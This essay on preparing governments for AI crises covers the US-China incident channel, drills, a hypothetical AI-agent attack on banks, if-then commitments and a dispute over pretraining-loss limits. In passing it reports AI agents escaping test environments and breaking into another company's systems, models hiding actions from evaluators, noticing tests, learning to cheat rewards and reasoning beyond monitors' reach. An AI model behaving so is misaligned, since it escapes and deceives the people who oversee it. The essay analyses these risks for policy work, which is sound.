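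Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct line in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. American experience with China has been worse. Kurt Campbell, then the top White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that existing hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

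The United States and China are now trying again with AI. They held an official AI dialogue in May 2024 but no others for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart talks, and *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary would lead the American side.

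On 25 and 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where Beijing writes "AI". Neither sentence about the channel defines an incident or specifies who will answer or how quickly. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) also reports a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, but describes China's one-page statement as light on details.

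Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said on television that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

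Even a vague understanding between the US and China can have some value. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that when they said humans would control nuclear weapons, each already wanted this for its own reasons, and neither made its policy depend on the other's. The same could be true of military AI. An incident channel requires a more specific agreement, because a person on each side has to know whom to call, which language to use and what authority they have to share secrets.

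The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless they have agencies that can test models, set thresholds and act on what they learn. Continuity is already a problem on the American side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the earlier talks, and the Treasury now leads.

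Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body modelled on a 1998 agreement under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. But China cancelled the meetings under the 1998 agreement in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until 2024. This is an obvious weakness in the model, since the two countries would need an AI channel to keep working during such disputes.

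### What planners have rehearsed

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two AI exercises in 2024. In the second, officials and companies worked through an attack on an AI system used in finance. About 150 specialists contributed to the resulting playbook, which CISA published in January 2025. It is mostly checklists of what a company should tell CISA and what CISA will do with that information. The checklists are practical, but companies take part voluntarily, and the playbook doesn't specify which agency decides when agencies disagree.

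In April 2024, financial authorities from the G7 countries rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack on financial firms in all seven countries. The exercise tested how they would share information and coordinate, which is most of what a payments emergency would require. However, China is not a member of the G7.

In a 2025 RAND exercise, players took the roles of senior American security officials during an AI-enabled infrastructure attack of unclear origin. Their preferred response depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. Investigators may need weeks to identify the source, so governments need some measures that make sense in all three cases, such as isolating damaged systems.

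Another RAND study from 2025 divides the response to a loss of control into detection, escalation and containment, and finds that companies and governments lack a shared definition of the emergency they are preparing for. A third study examines last resorts against an AI that has escaped onto the internet: shutting down the global internet, setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere, or releasing other AI programs to hunt it. All three might fail, and the first two would do enormous damage, which is a strong reason to catch such a system early.

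In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, urged the government in 2025 to include emergency preparedness in its planned AI law. Proposals like this rely mostly on analogy. Exercises are also biased, because their designers tend to include the problems they already worry about, but they are an inexpensive way to find out whether more than one agency thinks it is in charge.

### A payments attack, hour by hour

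Suppose criminals use AI agents to exploit an unknown flaw in software that connects banks to payment systems in Britain, Germany and the United States. The agents start with three banks one Tuesday morning, and the number of infected banks doubles every hour.

| London time | What happens | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A London bank sees payments that nobody ordered. Three banks are infected. | The bank, which must tell its supervisors immediately |
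| 12:00 | 24 banks are infected, in Britain and Germany. | Cyber agencies can advise; central banks can pause the payment systems they run |
| 14:00 | 96 banks are infected, and the working day begins in New York. | The Federal Reserve can pause its systems, the Treasury leads for the financial sector and the FBI investigates |
| 15:00 | 192 banks are infected. The software's maker releases a fix. | Each bank decides whether to install it |
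| 18:00 | Rumours spread, and people queue at cash machines. | Finance ministries and central banks, each speaking for its own country |

The first conflict comes at noon, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells banks to disconnect infected machines. The Bank of England would rather keep as many banks connected as possible, because a bank that doesn't receive the payments it expects may be unable to make its own. Each is giving good advice for the problem it is responsible for. The British authorities have a joint procedure for such emergencies and could probably settle this within an hour or two. But if British banks disconnect and nobody warns the authorities in Frankfurt, German banks will wait all afternoon for payments that aren't coming.

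At three o'clock a cyber agency tells banks to install the fix at once, while a bank supervisor wants them to test it first. The supervisor's caution is reasonable, because in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But infections are doubling every hour, so a three-hour test could leave eight times as many banks infected. The clearinghouse that Trump's order told the Treasury to form is meant to help by checking flaws and deciding which fixes are most urgent. It has no authority over British or German banks, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for it.

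Then investigators discover which AI model the criminals are using. If it is an open model running on their own computers, nobody can switch it off. If they are paying for a company's model, the company can close their accounts in minutes. The Commerce Department might also bar all foreign nationals from the model, as it did in June, and the company might again have to shut the model down for everyone. But Trump's executive order tells officials to help community banks use advanced models for defence, so the Commerce Department could deprive banks of a tool that other officials had just given them.

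By evening, the public message matters most. If American officials say that deposits are safe while a German regulator advises people to keep some cash at home, those who expect a rush for cash will have a reason to join it. The authorities should say which payments work, which don't and when they will give their next update. Finance ministries can guarantee deposits if the queues at banks grow. If the attack seems to come from Chinese servers, an American official could also try the new incident channel, provided someone has been assigned to answer it.

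Reporting rules would add little on the first day. A German bank has up to 24 hours to report a major incident after noticing it, and an American bank has 36 hours after concluding that it has one. Most banks would call for help sooner. The AI company might never have to report anything, because if the thieves take $400 million and nobody is hurt, the damage is below California's reporting threshold.

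The authorities could make most of these decisions without a general consensus about AI. They would need to know only whether the agents will find a way around the fix. A government AI institute could test that if it had the model and a copy of the banks' software.

### One coordinator or several?

A single coordinator could have settled the argument over the fix in minutes and given the public one message instead of different instructions from three countries. Zhu and colleagues found that people trust sources less when they conflict. But a coordinator who ordered an untested fix could stop payments in all three countries at once. Britain was slow to respond to Covid-19 at first because its advisers and ministers agreed too easily, and a central body with nobody to contradict it could make the same mistake.

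Power over AI models is also easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly lets its own party, but not its opponents, use a new model before an election. It proposes letting a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. These checks would make a bad order easier to end, but they would also reveal some things officials would rather keep secret.

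The best arrangement probably differs by task. Several bodies should judge the danger separately, because a second tester can catch the first one's mistake. American aviation works this way after a crash, with an accident investigator independent of the regulator it may have to criticise. Each decision should belong to one named authority. In the payments attack, the central bank would decide whether payments continue and the cyber agency would decide when to install the fix, and both would know their roles before Tuesday. Official advice should all appear in one place, with the time of each change, so that a bank manager doesn't have to compare four websites.

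An international coordinator could do little more than call meetings and pass on warnings, since no government would let a foreign body shut down its payment systems. The G7 comes close to filling this role for finance. The nearest equivalent for AI is an international network of government AI institutes, but its members formed it to compare testing methods, and China was not a founding member.

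## Can responses be agreed before the experts agree?

The authorities in the payments attack could have agreed before Tuesday on who would make which decisions. They could also have agreed on what to do once a certain number of banks were infected, even if they disagreed about how likely that was. If the same approach works for AI more generally, governments can prepare for a shock while experts still disagree.

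### Acting on the same test result

Suppose a company wants to release a new AI agent, and a government asks two experts how likely the agent is to escape human control. The sceptic says 2% and the worried expert says 40%. Both think the government should block the release if the chance is above 30%, so for now they give opposite advice.

The two experts agree to run a test. It raises an alarm half the time if the danger is real and 1% of the time if it isn't, so an alarm is 50 times as likely if the danger is real. Under Bayes' rule, each expert multiplies their odds by 50 after an alarm. The sceptic's odds rise from 2:98 to 100:98, a probability of 51%. The worried expert's odds rise from 40:60 to 2,000:60, a probability of 97%. If there is no alarm, both experts' odds roughly halve.

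| | Before the test | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 2% | 51% | 1% |
| Worried expert | 40% | 97% | 25% |
| Shared advice | None | Block the release | Allow it |

The two disagree more after the alarm than they did before, but they now want the same response. A government may therefore need something easier than agreement on a probability, which the Forecasting Research Institute's volunteers on opposing sides spent months trying to reach.

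Settling the terms before anyone runs the test also helps. The sceptic expects an alarm only 2% of the time, compared with 21% for the worried expert. The sceptic therefore expects to give up very little by promising in advance to act on an alarm.

The 30% threshold assumes that blocking the release would cost 30% as much as the harm it prevents, so blocking is worthwhile only if the chance of that harm is above 30%. Measures that cost less have lower thresholds. Even the sceptic would support extra monitoring, without any test, if it cost only 1% of the harm.

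All this fails if the experts disagree about what the result means. Suppose the alarm goes off when an agent hides its actions from an evaluator, and the sceptic thinks harmless agents do this 10% of the time because they imitate stories about scheming machines. For her, an alarm is only five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so it raises her estimate of the danger to just 9%. The worried expert's estimate still rises to 97%, so the test widens their disagreement. To change the sceptic's advice, an alarm would have to be at least 21 times as likely if the danger is real.

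The two experts could settle part of their disagreement beforehand by running the test on 300 older systems that both consider harmless. About three alarms would support the worried expert's reading, and about thirty would support the sceptic's. But a newer agent might behave differently from all 300.

A test can also fail by missing too many real dangers. If it caught only a fifth of them, a clean result would leave the worried expert's estimate at 35%, and she would still want to block the release. This could happen because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. If the sceptic would act only above 60%, perhaps because she thinks the state bears the burden of proof, even a perfectly understood alarm wouldn't be enough to make her act.

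### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of work on AI safety, applied this idea to AI companies in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. In one of his examples, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure users can't easily get it to do so. Someone who thinks no model will ever have this ability can sign without giving anything up. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky co-founded, makes the same point and adds that such commitments depend on accurate tests.

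Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set limits on the risks they would tolerate, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Many then published safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers use these to name dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. One way to test for that ability is to ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without it, and compare how many in each group succeed.

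People can still disagree about whether a threshold stated in words has been met. If 10% of the novices succeed without the model and 25% with it, they may dispute whether the model has "helped" enough. Anthropic faced a similar doubt in May 2025. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, so it switched on the stricter protections. This seems like the right way to handle an unclear result when the response has relatively few downsides.

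A company's promise is harder to keep when the response it requires is expensive. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Both decisions make sense for a company that expects others to race ahead, but they show how weak a commitment is when the company that made it can rewrite it. California's SB 53 helps somewhat because it lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, though the developer can still change the framework if it publishes its reasons.

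Triggers written into law can also go out of date. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a figure researchers were already disputing in 2025. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the company's models that year had used less, including some that were the most capable available. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold ten times lower. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same computation, so any fixed figure will catch fewer dangerous models each year. Legislators could have a technical body review the figure annually, though the companies would lobby that body too.

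### Support for workers that starts by itself

Governments have used triggers in economic policy for much longer. When people lose their jobs, they pay less tax and claim unemployment benefits, so money flows to them without a new vote. Economists call such policies automatic stabilisers. Some have an explicit threshold. American states can adopt a rule that gives jobless people up to 13 more weeks of benefits if the state's unemployment rate averages at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 10% higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years. At 8%, they get up to 20 more weeks.

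In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule under which the government would send people money once the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. Economists with very different politics could accept such a rule, since they only have to agree on what a recession looks like, not on whether one is coming.

Proposals since 2025 extend this thinking to AI. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policy ideas grouped by how badly AI disrupts work, from training grants in nearly any future to sovereign wealth funds in the most extreme. Adding triggers would mean setting the figure at which a government moves from one group of policies to the next. At a Hoover Institution event in March 2026, Anthropic's Peter McCrory argued for a "state-dependent response thought out ahead of time", in case unemployment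 spikes while workers' share of national income falls. Stanford News' *What should governments do about AI and jobs?* (2026) reports that speakers at the event also worried that official statistics would arrive too slowly. McCrory named the right indicators but not the levels at which a government should act, which is what people would disagree about.

The existing levels are poorly suited to AI. American unemployment was 4.3% in January 2026, and reaching 6.5% nationally would take nearly four million more unemployed people. Yet the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations has kept widening. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, and people who have never had a job usually can't claim American unemployment benefits.

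The requirement that unemployment be higher than before is a worse problem. Suppose AI pushes a state's unemployment rate from 4% to 7%, and it stays there. The extra benefits start in the first year and continue in the second, because 7% is still well above the rate two years earlier. In the third year, the rate is no higher than in either of the previous two, so the benefits stop even though unemployment hasn't fallen. Congress had to loosen this rule temporarily after the 2008 crisis. The rule was designed for recessions, on the assumption that the jobs would return, and with AI they might not.

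A government could instead tie support to the employment rate of people under 26, without requiring that the rate keep falling. It would have to choose its data carefully, because payroll records and national surveys show gaps of different sizes. But it wouldn't have to settle whether AI caused the gap, because a graduate without work needs the money either way. The cause matters much more for a response such as a tax on AI, and better data would help to establish it. A November 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would make large companies report every quarter how many workers they had laid off because of AI.

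A government that acts early will sometimes respond to a false alarm. Unemployment crossed Sahm's threshold in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed, partly because immigration had added many people to the workforce. She had suggested payments worth about 0.7% of national output, so responding to that false alarm would have cost roughly $200 billion. A government can limit such losses by starting with small payments and raising them if the indicator stays above the threshold.

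### A speed limit based on predicting text

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger for the whole AI industry based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Lower scores are better. A score of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options for the next piece of text.

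Developers usually report the logarithm of this score, known as pretraining loss. They measure it after a model has learned from huge amounts of text (pretraining) and before it practises tasks and earns rewards for success (reinforcement learning). KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

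Pachocki wanted each company to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross a limit only after reaching a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. This is an if-then commitment with a numerical threshold. Loss is an attractive measure because it summarizes broad ability in one figure and is available early, before a model has learned to act on its own.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, built on this idea on 30 November. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who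 would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read it as a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is too harsh on the idea, but fair to the current proposal, because it gives no number that a company could exceed.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

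Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards, in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's figures with a score that Anthropic calculates by combining many tests of ability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable.

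Loss is also easy to game. A developer could make it look worse by changing the last part of pretraining, then recover the ability in reinforcement learning. Customers wouldn't mind, because they never see the loss. But a developer that wanted to look weaker on tests of ability would have to sell a worse product or lie.

Kaplan's third worry is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. His evidence so far is limited. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. But Kaplan acknowledges that the strongest was also the best at noticing it was being tested.

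OpenAI has the opposite worry. It has found that models with lower loss can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so no monitor can read it. The two companies therefore disagree about which stage of training makes AI harder to control, and about what a low loss means. The sceptic and the worried expert have the same disagreement, and more loss figures won't resolve it. The companies also compete with each other, and each might prefer a limit that suits its own methods.

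A common limit on loss would be hard to set in practice. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies split text into pieces differently and test on different data, so their scores aren't comparable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but this doesn't show which model is better. A common limit would need a common set of test documents, which someone would have to keep out of every company's training data. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If so, nobody can choose a limit just short of a particular danger.

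A cap might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses evidence from models that anyone can download. Among those with equally good pretraining, ability has grown about half as fast as among the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure it would hold, since companies under a cap would put far more effort into everything else.

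Any margin below the current level could also disappear quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.05 below the loss of today's best model would give regulators about four months at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one.

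Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of ability after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators working inside the companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to allow. Several measures together are harder to game than one, but they raise more false alarms. If each of three unrelated measures gives a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one will do so 14% of the time. Companies will have to decide beforehand whether one alarm is enough to trigger a response.

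The exchange was unusually quick and useful for a dispute between rivals. Within two weeks, both companies had released figures they normally keep secret, and they agree that some condition should have to be met before AI improves itself without human oversight. Each has also acted alone. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The 14-day rule is modest, but unlike the proposed limits it sets a specific number, and an evaluator inside the company could check whether it was followed.

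### Waiting for a crisis

Some people think this kind of preparation can't achieve much until something goes badly wrong. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that fast progress on global rules for AI may be politically possible only in a crisis. History gives this view decent support. Governments adopted their convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, and the G20 countries agreed on their $1.1 trillion package during a financial collapse. But crises aren't always necessary. The United States and China announced their AI incident channel in September 2026 after several alarming incidents but no disaster, though the channel is still vague.

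Leicht accepts that a shock can make new policy possible but thinks it is foolish to count on one. France took Germany's rearmament in the 1930s as a warning and hurried to finish the Maginot Line fortifications, which German forces went around in 1940.

Leicht first questions whether a useful shock will come at all. Safeguards may stop amateurs from doing much harm with AI, so there may be no small disasters to serve as warnings. The first large disaster may then come from a determined group that got past the safeguards. Jobs may disappear too gradually to make headlines in any single month. Near misses also rarely change politics. Events in the summer of 2026 mostly support this, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports of escaped agents caused less alarm than one researcher's resignation.

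People may also fail to connect a shock to AI in time. A cyberattack planned with AI can look like the work of an unusually skilled gang, and investigators may need months to discover that AI was involved. By then politicians will have tightened rules for network security and turned to other issues. Leicht concedes that such measures may be good policy anyway. They would probably have been the best response to the attacks of autumn 2026, because ordinary precautions could have stopped nearly all of them. But tighter network security would do little about an agent that escapes its developer's control.

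Finally, a shock may build support for the wrong policy. Luck partly determines which events the media pick up, and Leicht cites the uproar over DeepSeek's R1 as a big reaction to a fairly small technical advance. If the first major AI scandal is a faked video that disrupts an election, governments may pass laws about faked videos and feel that they have dealt with AI. Parties and lobby groups will have taken their positions by the next shock, which makes it harder to change course again.

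If Chatham House is right, the most valuable preparation is to draft agreements and emergency laws before a crisis. Two US Treasury officials did something like this in April 2008, before that year's crash, when they wrote a short plan for rescuing the banks, known as "Break the Glass". It became the starting point for the $700 billion fund that autumn. The plan mainly proposed buying bad assets, but it also listed alternatives, including the direct investment in banks that the government eventually chose. Having a plan ready saved time, though it probably mattered more that the plan included several options.

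Other preparations follow from Leicht's argument. Investigators need the skills and access to find out quickly whether AI was involved in an attack, while people are still paying attention. Those who worry about superintelligence should build alliances with unions and others who will lead the debate if the first shock is about jobs. Anyone with a good policy that could pass today should try to pass it now. Plans also need a way to expire if nothing happens. In an undated paper, Chatham House recommends that policymakers state the assumptions behind a policy, such as steady growth in AI's abilities, and work out what the policy would cost if that growth stopped.

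Leicht has the stronger case about what to do now, because waiting for a crisis means accepting the harm it causes. Triggers partly answer both of them, since a government can tie a response to something much smaller than a disaster. Suppose governments had required in 2025 that any developer whose agent broke into another company's systems hand its records to independent testers within a day. People who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could have supported that as ordinary security policy. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following summer, the testers would have had the records by the next day, whether or not the story made the news.
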